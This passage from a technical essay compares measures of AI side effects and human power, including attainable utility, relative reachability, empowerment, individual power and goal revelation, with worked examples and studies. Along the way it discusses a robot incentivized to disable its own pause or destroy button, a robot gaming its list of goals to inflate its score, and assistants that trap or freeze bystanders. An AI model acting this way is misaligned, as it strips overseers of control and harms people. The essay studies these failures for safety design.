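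A version of the vase room shows the effect of such a record. Suppose the robot takes three steps in the middle of the room and then drives left or right. At each step it can wait, beep, or push the spot where the vase stands. Without a record of its actions, pushing at the first step lowers average optimal value by 0.133, and beeping doesn't lower it. If the state includes a log of every action, the robot can reach 3 × 3 × 2, or 18, end states after any first step. Average optimal value is then 18/19 whichever action comes first, so breaking the vase doesn't lower it, just as if the model had omitted the vase. Relative reachability fails differently, by penalizing beeping as much as pushing. Compared with waiting, each makes 18 of the 54 possible logs unreachable, so each has a penalty of 0.33. The expected AUP change is also the same for both, about 0.05.

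Turner replied in a post titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He had once agreed with Ofer but now thought the view was wrong. Designers give an agent a particular encoding of states, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and of actions, such as numbers sent to motors. If what the agent observes next depends only on its present observation and latest action, these encodings and the environment's behavior determine the model. A modeler therefore can't assume that Pac-Man's "game over" screen stands for an astronomical number of states, because that would be a false factual claim about the encoding. If it were true, Turner says, optimal agents would tend to run into the ghost, because they would have so many endings to choose from.

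Another commenter, Adam, objected that this moves the subjective choice to the design of the interface. One could describe Pac-Man with only three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and "live happily ever after." Moving away from the ghost would then give the agent no more power than moving towards it. Adam expected that the need for good performance would rule out such a coarse model, and that the need for simplicity would rule out modeling Ofer's blog. The remaining models would mostly give similar results about power.

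Turner answered with a procedure in which a forecaster starts with the underlying environment, considers the encodings that designers might give the agent, assigns a goal distribution to each encoding, and works out what the theory predicts. He thought it plausible that the encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim that it would. In the sealed-vase example, however, the encoding determines which choice wins.

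Ofer's second example is a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written. If the chatbot can keep sending messages after the customer closes the browser window, nothing can reduce the number of texts it can still produce, and POWER is the same in every state. Turner accepted this and saw no problem with it, because in such a model most goals do not favor any particular kind of text.

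Ofer then described a chatbot in a world like Earth, where the state records the position of every atom and the reward is the money the customer pays. The best policy might be a message that leads the customer to start a program that takes over most of the world's computers. Turner replied that one reward function might favor such a message, but this doesn't show that most would, since nothing in that world can limit what the chatbot writes. Ofer answered that the argument was never about most reward functions, that a uniform sample of them seemed irrelevant, and that he thought simpler ones should have more weight.

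The two were partly answering different questions, and they agreed on an important case. Ofer accepted that when an agent can lose its influence over the environment, POWER should generally be higher in states where it keeps that influence. Such a loss is still visible with the log. If pushing the vase also short-circuits the robot, only one end state remains, and average optimal value is 0.5 instead of 0.947. The log hides differences between states in which the agent can still act, and many side effects are differences of this kind.

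Turner's position is sound for forecasting the behavior of an agent whose encoding is known, if the agent is optimal and pursues its reward. It is less useful to a reviewer who wants to know what happened to the room, because an encoding designed for the task may omit the vase, and the reviewer is free to use another. For many current systems, Turner's position also leads back to Ofer's example. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* that agents built on language models commonly use the full history of their observations and actions as their state. Every new history is then a new state, as with the log in Ofer's example, which looked contrived in 2021 but is now a standard design.

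Ofer's original conclusion, that the reward distribution has to be well chosen, therefore stands, and Turner's own reasoning supports it. He pointed out that if the goal distribution comes from a model without a log, its goals ignore the log, so adding a log to the model changes nothing. With such goals, the loss in the vase room is again 0.133.

### Goals that depend on features

A feature-based goal rewards chosen features of the state instead of assigning each state its own reward. Most rewards that people write are feature-based, such as points for touchdowns in a football program. In 2022, Turner acknowledged that most permutations of such goals are implausible and worked out what his counting argument implies for feature-based goals.

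His first example is a small grid in which an agent can go left, to a triangle or a blank square, or right, to a circle, a star or a blank square. The reward depends only on the shape under the agent, so a goal consists of three weights, one for each shape. Rearranging rewards over individual squares guarantees only that going right is optimal in at least half of the arrangements. Rearranging the three weights raises this minimum to two thirds, because the triangle gets the largest weight in only one arrangement out of three.

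In a second grid, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's x and y coordinates. If going up leads to (0, 1) and going right leads to (1, 0), swapping the two weights turns a goal that favors up into one that favors right. But suppose the agent can reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) on the left and (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the right. Although both sides have the same number of squares, an agent whose weights are both −1 always prefers the left, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. The counting argument therefore guarantees nothing about either side.

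The choice of features can also remove an incentive to stay alive. If the only features are "alive" and "dead," swapping their weights turns each goal that favors survival into one that favors death, so the ratio of survival-favoring goals to death-favoring goals is 1 to 1. Turner notes that the ratio could be 1,000 to 1 or higher if every state has its own reward.

To compare feature-based goals with independent uniform rewards, let the vase room have one feature for the side of the room, one for the vase and one for each of n lamps. Each lamp is either on or off. Every feature has the value 0 or 1, and a goal draws a separate weight for each, uniformly between −1 and 1:

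R = w_side · x_side + w_vase · x_vase + w_1 · x_1 + … + w_n · x_n

The robot sets a feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if it is negative. On average, each feature it controls therefore adds

E( max(w, 0) ) = ½ · ∫₀¹ w dw = 1/4

With an intact vase, average attainable utility is (n + 2)/4. Breaking the vase fixes x_vase at 0 and lowers the average by 0.25, however many lamps there are. The robot therefore loses 1/(n + 2) of its total attainable utility, which is a half with no lamps, a tenth with eight and a hundredth with 98. If AUP's scaling term is total attainable utility, adding lamps shrinks the scaled penalty in the same proportion. A designer who expects to add features should keep the unscaled penalty, or use a fixed mild action as the scale.

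Feature-based goals also give sealing the vase and breaking it the same score. Either action fixes the vase feature, at 1 or at 0, and a fixed feature adds nothing on average because positive and negative weights cancel out. The patterns of shards have no effect unless the designer gives them their own features. If "intact" and each of the ten patterns have separate weights, the robot can choose the best of eleven weights before the vase breaks and the best of ten afterwards, so breaking it lowers the average best weight by only 0.015.

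Two other details of the feature list affect the result:

- If the designer records the vase twice under different names, the cost rises from 0.25 to 0.33.
- If all weights are between 0 and 1, breaking the vase costs 0.5 when the feature is "intact" and nothing when the feature is "broken."

Theory can help choose features, but only among states that the model already distinguishes. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) studies which features give the best average performance on random goals, for a method that adapts quickly to new goals. The best features are the same whether the goals are Gaussian random rewards, a single random goal state, or a few random rewards scattered over the states.

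### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining groups situations into cells and treats everything in a cell as the same state. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed defining the cells by millions or even billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that a powerful AI could not gain control of the world without disturbing many of these facts. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI only estimates how its own activation would change their probabilities.

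They advise leaving out variables that are too closely tied to whether the AI is running. The AI's own electricity use would show that it is on even if it did nothing important. A whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

One of their penalties compares the world in which the AI is turned on (X) with the world in which it is not (¬X):

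R = max_w | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

V_w is the list of values that all the variables take in world w. Irrelevant detail weakens this formula too. Suppose that the AI is certain to break a vase that would otherwise survive. If the vase is the only variable, R is 1. Adding ten fair coin flips unrelated to the AI splits each case into 1,024 equally likely cells, and R falls to about 0.001. An AI that forced all the variables to particular values would still have an R close to 1, and Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to prevent this kind of takeover. For smaller damage, it would be better to add up the differences over all cells and halve the total, which gives 1 for the broken vase with or without the coins. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum might work.

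Continuous quantities need what they call "a sensible binning," and bin width affects measured power, as the number of lamp settings did. Suppose the robot controls a thermostat with a range of five degrees. If the state records whole degrees as five settings, breaking the vase lowers measured power by 0.043 under independent uniform rewards. If it records tenths of a degree as fifty settings, breaking the vase lowers it by 0.005. A reviewer can set the bin width to the smallest temperature difference anyone in the room would notice, then repeat the calculation with bins half and twice as wide.

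A supervisor can also decide separately for each feature whether the agent may change it. Krakovna and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhang and co-authors in which an agent changes some features freely and asks before changing others. Krakovna and colleagues call such approaches promising but not yet general, because someone has to provide the features. In the vase room, the supervisor could let the robot change the lamp but require it to ask about the vase.

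### Features the agent can control

Another way to shorten the list is to keep only what the agent can affect. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) divides the state into variables that the agent's actions influence and variables that they cannot, to make learning more efficient. The same division helps to measure power. Suppose the state records ten kinds of weather outside the window. If the robot knows the weather before it acts, breaking the vase still lowers average optimal value by 0.133, because the weather doesn't change how many endings the robot can choose from. But relative reachability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because it averages over all 40 combinations, including those with weather that won't occur. If the weather is settled only after the robot has chosen its ending, the reduction in average optimal value also shrinks, to about 0.04. Removing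 the weather from the state restores both measures.

Several methods learn which features an agent controls. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) uses the fact that an action usually affects only a few variables, while the rest change by themselves. From images alone, its method recovered the variables that actions can influence separately in three small test worlds. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) tests for control by randomizing the agent's actions. Without this step, a distraction can be misclassified as controllable if it tends to change together with something the agent controls. Random actions break this link. In simulated movement tasks, an agent given every variable did badly once there were enough distractions. An agent given only the variables selected by the test did about as well as one given the right variables from the start.

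Some of these methods come with guarantees that don't hold when the agent can cause irreversible damage. One family trains a network to guess, from two observations, which actions the agent took between them, and discards information that doesn't help it guess. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists the conditions under which one such method, AC-State, provably recovers the controllable part of the state. These include deterministic transitions and a bounded diameter, meaning the agent can get from any controllable state to any other within a fixed number of steps. The second condition fails if the agent can break a vase that nobody can mend. Later work also found that the method can fail when the controllable part of the state moves in a repeating cycle.

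Even a perfect division between what the robot controls and what it doesn't would not produce the right list. The lamp and the shards would stay in the model because the robot controls both. The model would leave out whether a barefoot child is in the room, which the robot does not control but which determines how much harm the shards can do. The list would also depend on the robot's experience. If the robot never touched the vase in training, the data would not show that it could break the vase.

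### What learned encodings miss

In SafeLife, AUP's auxiliary goal came from a learned encoding of images, so the designers did not choose the features. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary action values do not reflect. Their agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells centered on itself. A household robot with a similarly limited view could start a leak three floors below and receive no penalty if its images and its prospects for the auxiliary goal stayed the same.

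Small objects can disappear even at close range. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) tests this on scenes with a robot arm. World models are networks that predict what will happen next, often from a compressed description of the scene. The test trains a second network to rebuild the original image from that description. The images rebuilt from two of the three models, LeWM and SMWM, showed the general layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects. Doubling the depth of the second network did not remove the errors. The third model, which the paper introduces, preserved the gripper, a mug and a plate more accurately.

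Encoders that represent a scene as a set of objects have a related weakness. *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) reports that its method sometimes fails to encode very small objects separately. If the encoder combines a small vase with the table under it, goals based on separate objects can't refer to the vase alone.

Some encoders leave things out on purpose. *TaskSense* (2026) describes a world model that filters each image to keep what matters for control, then learns to rebuild only the filtered image. Rebuilding the whole image would push the encoding to keep the details that the filter removed. Filtering makes sense for an agent with one task. But a side-effect penalty based on such an encoding would miss damage to anything the filter removes, and side effects are by definition outside the task.

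Language models have difficulty predicting side effects. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on predicting how a described world changes after an action. Every model scored lower when the action changed something its description didn't mention than when it changed nothing. The models averaged 38% on 32 questions about how side effects spread. A designer who relies on a language model to predict what an action does to the room could therefore record the vase correctly and still miss that moving the table breaks it.

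### Learned abstractions for language model agents

Chittepu and colleagues look for a short summary that can replace an agent's full history. A small program updates the summary after every step, using only the previous summary, the latest action and the new observation. A language model proposes many of these programs, and the search favors those that shorten the agent's input while keeping its success rate close to what it achieves with the full history. The summaries cut the average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld, two text-based test environments. Across ten families of tasks, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

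This removes most of the action log, but it selects features by task success alone. A program that omits the vase scores just as well if no task depends on it. Chittepu and colleagues contrast their criterion with older, stricter ones, which merge two situations only if they have the same rewards and transitions, or have the same action values, or lead to the same action. For a measure of power, merging must leave attainable utility unchanged for every goal in the measure. This is almost impossible when each end state's reward is drawn independently, because nearly every draw gives two different end states different rewards. A designer therefore has to restrict the goals before shortening the list of features. The method's summaries come from ordinary code, so a reviewer can read the program and see whether it tracks the vase.

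When the encoding is a set of numbers inside a network, the reviewer needs another kind of test. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, ask how much worse a controller performs because its input merges situations that call for different decisions. Their controller chooses whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. They compare the best possible controller given the full facts with the best possible one given only selected features. This separates the effect of missing information from that of poor training, which simply trying to read a fact out of the features can't do.

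Two requests, picked afterwards as an illustration, had the same values for both selected features, although one person wanted a message about an accessible meeting and the other wanted fabricated supporting documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, helping had a loss of 0 for the first request and 0.8 for the second, while refusing had losses of 0.525 and 0.1. A controller with the full facts helps the first person and refuses the second, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller with only the two features can't tell the requests apart, so it does best by refusing both, for an average loss of 0.31. Over larger sets of requests to SmolLM2, a small language model, relying on two on/off features raised the lowest achievable loss by 0.03 to 0.12, even when the controller also had the text of the policy it was meant to apply.

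A reviewer could use the same comparison on a model of the vase room by collecting situations that the encoding merges and asking people what the robot should do in each. Checking pairs of situations isn't enough, because three situations can have no best action in common even when every two of them do. Suppose the robot can carry on, take a detour or ask. Carrying on and asking might tie for best in one situation, asking and taking the detour in another, and taking the detour and carrying on in a third. Li and Shen prove that with m possible strategies, the smallest groups with such a conflict never contain more than m situations, so with three actions the reviewer has to check groups of up to three.

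## Measuring the power people keep

The side-effect penalties described so far protect the robot's own options, which are only an indirect guide to people's options. A tall robot that leaves the salt on the top shelf loses no options, because it can reach the salt again, but a short person who cooks next has to fetch something to stand on. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) used this case, among others, to argue that an agent should consider other people's prospects directly.

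### Other people's value functions

Their agent finishes its own task first, and other people then use the same environment. A value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect from each state. The designer lists a finite set of value functions and gives each a probability P(V). When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

α · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

where α sets how much other people's prospects count. The value functions can belong to different people, or they can be several guesses about what one person wants. The value functions also need not assume that people act in the best possible way. If they all belong to the agent itself, are optimal and involve no discounting, the formula reduces to the basic future-task reward in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper.

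Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated kitchen. The table shows how many extra steps the agent took, and then how many the next person needed.

| Scenario | No extra reward | Based on the agent's abilities | Based on the next person's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next person has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
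| Salt: the next person is short | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next person needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, 2 steps saved | 1, 2 steps saved |

In the peanut scenario, cleaning takes one step and would be enough for the agent, so an agent that considers only its own abilities stops there. Disinfecting takes two steps, but the person with the allergy can't cook without it. In the other two scenarios, the agent's own abilities were a good guide because they matched the next person's in every way that mattered.

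How the designer combines the value functions also changes what the agent does. In another test, six agents at different doors all wanted to play with the same doll, and the first to enter decided where to leave it. When the reward averaged the values for all six, the first agent left the doll near the majority. When the reward used the worst case, the agent chose the place that minimized the distance to the farthest agent. When the reward counted losses relative to the starting state but not gains, the agent left the doll where it had found it, because any move would have made things worse for one of the others. An agent that considered only its own return left the doll at its own door.

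The weight α also affects the agent's behavior. In a test with a shared key, an agent with α = 1 left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five other agents could enter. At α = 5 it walked to a room open to four of them, and at α = 25 to one open to all five. But a higher weight can also leave agents worse off. In a world where agents build boxes, a high α led the first agent to carry materials for the second and lose so much reward itself that their average reward fell. In a test with separate weights for each person, an agent that gave a gardener a high weight built a fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer path.

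In an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also described a reward based on the person who would be worst off, and a variant for people who act at the same time as the agent.

In most of these tests the agent knew the next person's value function exactly, and in the rest it considered only a few possibilities. The results show what an agent can do with the right value functions, but they give no evidence that a designer could find them. A person whose rewards are on a larger scale also counts for more, as an auxiliary goal does in AUP.

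### Empowerment

Empowerment needs no information about anyone's goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to later states:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the later state, and I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which is how many bits we learn about one by observing the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions over A. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results. Randomness in the results lowers empowerment. For example, a switch that always works gives 1 bit, but one that does the opposite one time in ten gives 0.53 bits.

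Suppose a person in the vase room has the same options as the robot had. With four possible endings, the person's empowerment is 2 bits, and it falls to 1 bit when the vase breaks. As with the other measures, omitting the vase from the state hides this loss. The loss is also hidden if the state is whatever the person's sensors register and the person can't see the vase, or if the designer lists only "go left" and "go right" as actions and forgets that the person can touch the vase. Measuring empowerment therefore doesn't require a list of goals, but it does require lists of actions and features.

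The logarithm removes one of the distortions that affected average optimal value. If the person can also set a lamp to any of ten levels, breaking the vase reduces the endings from 40 to 20, and the loss is still exactly 1 bit. But the distortion from selectable patterns of shards remains. If the person can choose among ten patterns instead of setting the lamp, breaking the vase reduces the endings from 22 to 20, a loss of 0.14 bits. If the person must either seal the vase away or break it, sealing leaves 1 bit and breaking leaves 4.3. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raise the related concern that features nobody wants to control may influence empowerment.

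Developers have nevertheless begun to use empowerment to train assistants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents a method for fine-tuning language models to maximize the empowerment of the person they help, using only existing human-written text. The method aims to produce an assistant that leaves important decisions to the person.

### Individual power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, defines a goal as a set of states, which a person attains when the world enters any of them. For example, the goal "the vase is intact" is the set of all states with an intact vase. The robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would act to pursue each one, but it does not guess which goal the person has. Every state must belong to at least one goal on the list, a condition called coverage. The current state then always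 fulfills some goal, so a person's score can't fall below zero.

The measure starts from the person's capability C for each goal g:

- If the current state is in g, C is 1.
- If the run has ended outside g, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is a discount factor γ times the expected capability at the next step.

C is therefore the discounted probability that the person attains g. It depends on the robot's policy, the person's modeled behavior, and other people's behavior averaged over their possible goals. Unlike attainable utility, it doesn't assume the person follows the best possible policy. Since C lies between 0 and 1, nobody gains influence by having larger rewards.

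Individual power then combines the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ, with ζ > 1

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions, or axioms, that they think any such score should meet:

- The score rises continuously with each capability and does not depend on the names of the goals.
- If a person has the same capability for some goal in two situations, that shared value does not affect which situation scores higher.
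- Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.
- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score.
- Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, as a delay would, does not change which situation scores higher.
- When two situations are independent and the goals are combinations of one goal from each, the scores add.

A classical result in economics shows that, under the first two conditions, the measure must be an increasing function of a sum of transformed capabilities, Σ f(C). The condition on unattainable goals makes f(0) equal to 0 and keeps f the same however many goals there are. The condition on moving capability makes f curve upwards. The condition on delay leaves positive powers, logarithms and negative powers of C as candidates for f, but the last two are undefined at C = 0. Only C^ζ remains, up to a constant, and the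 upward curve makes ζ greater than 1. The last condition makes the outer function a logarithm, because capabilities for independent goals multiply, so the sums multiply too, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Setting the exponent ζ above 1 gives more weight to goals a person can reliably achieve. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, has a capability of 1/2 for each of four goals and scores log₂(4 × 1/4), or 0. With ζ = 1, both would score 1 bit.

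The axioms allow more than one way of calculating capability, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest. The axioms also don't fix the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly for symmetry. With that value, and if coverage is ignored, a person whose ending is drawn at random from k goals scores −log₂ k, which is the negative of the score for full control.

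The model of human behavior can change the result as much as the exponent does. Suppose a person chooses from a menu in which every option fulfills a different goal, and is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the score peaks at 1.09 bits with about six options. With 20 options it falls to 0.65 bits, because the person picks the right one just 28% of the time. Empowerment rises from 2.6 to 4.3 bits over the same range, so a robot that maximized empowerment would keep adding options.

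The 2026 paper contains proofs and small worked models but no training experiments. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier form of the measure in one small grid world. A locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, and its list of possible goals contained every open square. In all five training runs, it learned to get the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behavior without the robot inferring the person's goal, at least where opening a door helps with almost any goal. The test had one person and one list of goals, so it provides no evidence about other lists or trade-offs between people.

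### How the list of goals changes the score

The way the designer lists goals affects the score. Without discounting, and counting only goals not yet attained, someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty has an individual power of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the designer replaces one of the four with ten versions of it, each of which the person can also choose, there are 13 goals and the score rises to 3.7 bits, although nothing in the world has changed. Giving the person the ability to attain four entirely new goals would have raised it only to 3 bits.

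The exponent can also lower the score. Suppose the ten versions are patterns of shards that fall at random, so the person attains the intended one only a tenth of the time. With ζ = 2, each version contributes 0.1², or 0.01, so the ten together contribute 0.1, where the single goal contributed 1. The score falls from 2 bits to 1.63, again without any change in the room.

The axiom about names makes the score depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, so a designer can't give each of the ten versions a tenth of the usual weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest elsewhere in the paper that an average over changing beliefs about people's goals could replace the plain sum, which would allow unequal weights.

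They acknowledge that some goals can distort the score by having many more variations than others or by being much broader. One remedy they consider is to drop the separate list of goals and make every state a goal. Whoever defines the states then decides what counts as a goal, and duplicated states inflate the score much as they do for POWER. They had warned in their 2025 paper that goals consisting of single end states would work poorly when someone refines the model.

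The list of goals can affect whether a robot leaves its own off switch working. In one of the 2026 paper's models, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. The person's possible goals include pausing and destroying the robot, so each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power. If the person has 100 bits of power from other goals while the robot runs and 90 while it is paused, the robot leaves the pause button on as long as the chance of a press at each step is below about 1 in 11. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. If the designer left the robot's status out of the list of goals, a working button would add no power and would risk the loss of 10 bits, so the robot would have a reason to disable both buttons.

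### Goal revelation

Individual power and empowerment are both in bits, but they can disagree sharply. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect them through a third quantity. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who watches what happens would learn about what the person wanted. They prove that

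B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

where B is a minimum that depends on individual power. If people usually attain what they pursue, an observer can guess the goal by checking which one came about. For N equally likely goals, e = 1 − 2^I/N is an upper limit on how often that guess is wrong, and a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

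Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, and B is 0 if e is above (N − 1)/N. With four goals, each attained 90% of the time, and ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and B is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. Goal revelation can't exceed the information from the person's actions, because the goal affects the world only through them. That information can't exceed empowerment, which is its maximum over all ways of acting.

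None of these inequalities holds in reverse, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample for each. In the first, a robot chooses what a person's controls do for three steps. It can connect them to a board of seven switches unrelated to the person's four goals. At each step the person flips one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories. Or it can connect them to the four goals, which allows only 13 histories, because the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one.

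In the other example, a person has two goals and a button for each. Each button achieves its goal 90% of the time, and when it fails, the outcome is the same whichever button the person pressed. Someone then swaps the wiring, but the person keeps pressing the same buttons.

| What the controls do | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip seven irrelevant switches | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
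| Bring about the four goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Two buttons, correct wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Two buttons, swapped wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0 |

A robot that maximizes empowerment would choose the irrelevant switches, and its preference for them would grow with the number of switches or steps. Measuring goal revelation exposes this mistake but not the swapped wiring, because an observer who knows about the swap can still tell the two goals apart. Only a measure of attainment distinguishes the last two rows. The harm from the swap depends on the model of behavior, since a person who noticed the swap could press the other button.

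The proof of the minimum B requires goals that exclude each other. Suppose a robot carries a person through four rooms in turn, whatever the person does. If there are four goals, each to be in a different room at some point, the person attains all of them. Without discounting, the person's individual power is 2 bits, but their empowerment and goal revelation are both zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this by counting only the first goal attained, which reduces individual power in the example to zero. The 2026 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure requires coverage but does not require goals to exclude each other, so its score can be high for someone who decides nothing.

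When goals overlap, a reviewer can estimate a separate minimum for goal revelation from records of a deployed system. The reviewer compares how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often they would attain it by chance. If there are ten goals, people succeed 80% of the time, and an average run fulfills two of the ten, the rate by chance is 20% and goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits. The records have to show which goal each person was pursuing. The minimum is also above zero when people attain their goals less often than they would by chance, so the reviewer has to check the success rate too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise using this minimum to monitor a system and never to train it.

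They also compared the quantities in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, where a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274, and the inequalities held in all 50,000 states. The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the highest goal revelation and the highest B in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so this is much more agreement than chance would produce, although the authors liken it to a coin flip. The state with the highest B was on average in the 96th percentile for goal revelation. These environments favor agreement, since every outcome is a goal and nobody has rewired anything. Agreement fell when the authors added actions and outcomes.

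### Gaming the list of goals

A robot that maximizes individual power has a reason to influence the list of goals. If it helps to build or update the list, it could raise its score by splitting goals that people can already attain, without helping anyone. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about the world and human goals, but they warn that the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking." Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that a robot can game its choice of goals, and they announce a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural change to fix it.

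Goal revelation can expose the crudest version of this. Suppose the list contains one goal ten times under different names, along with three others. Individual power is 3.7 bits, the same as for 13 different goals. But the person behaves the same way for all ten copies, so an observer can't tell them apart. If the 13 entries are equally likely, goal revelation is only 1.15 bits, compared with 2 bits when each of the four goals is listed once. A large gap between individual power and goal revelation is a reason to look for duplicates.

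The comparison doesn't help if the ten versions differ in a trivial way that the person could choose, such as the pattern of shards. An observer could then tell all 13 goals apart, so goal revelation would also be 3.7 bits. A designer can at least fix the list of goals before the robot acts and keep it out of the robot's control.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A robot that increases one person's power can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first circulated as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They used five-by-five grids, each containing walls, movable boxes, a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander. They estimated the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps and added up the estimates over the episode. By their definition, the assistant disempowers the bystander if this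 total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

Measuring how much people's actions influence what happens can reveal a loss that measures of reachability miss. If a robot carries a person from room to room, the person can still reach every room, but their actions no longer influence where they go.

The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant. One type maximized the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it.

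| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without occupying a square | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost power in different ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed that corner. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise. The other version already assumes a bystander who moves at random when it estimates the user's empowerment,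 so it gains less from freezing anyone.

Both versions used the same layouts, so the differences within a row come from what the assistant was trained to do. These differences are statistically significant only in the last two rows. The percentages also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. That comparison is easier to pass in the last row, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander. The percentages don't measure how much power the bystander lost. Yang and colleagues prove a general theorem about when such losses occur, but its main condition is that the bystander loses more from some of the assistant's actions than they gain from the rest, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments.

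One remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues tried in 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Training on the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the others, and it significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weighted both people equally, and the authors see no obviously correct way to choose other weights.

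Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper replaces the plain sum with one that favors people who have little power:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

I_h is the individual power of person h, and ξ > 0 sets how strongly the formula favors people with the least power. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit of power each and one loses it, no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. With ξ = 2, even increases for three others who also started with 1 bit each can't make up for it.

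This protection depends on describing everyone's goals in equal detail. Suppose Ana and Ben can each attain four goals, but the robot's list divides each of Ana's into ten selectable versions. Ana then appears to have 5.3 bits of power and Ben 2. With ξ = 1, P is 1.86 bits. Taking away half of Ana's goals lowers P by 0.13 bits, while taking away half of Ben's lowers it by 0.93. Either person would lose half of what they can do, but a robot that has to restrict one of them will restrict Ana because its list describes her goals more finely.

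## Testing whether the score reflects outcomes people care about

If the robot's list can make Ana look powerful just by describing her goals in fine detail, a reviewer needs a way to check the score against what Ana would lose. The first step is to work out how large her losses on individual goals can be when the average loss over many goals is small.

### What an average can hide

Take a goal distribution D and an action, and calculate the share of attainable utility that the action removes for each goal. Every loss is then between 0 and 1. Let m be the average loss over all of D. Goals that bear on outcomes people care about make up a share p of D and have an average loss of h, while the rest have an average loss of o. Then

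m = p · h + (1 − p) · o

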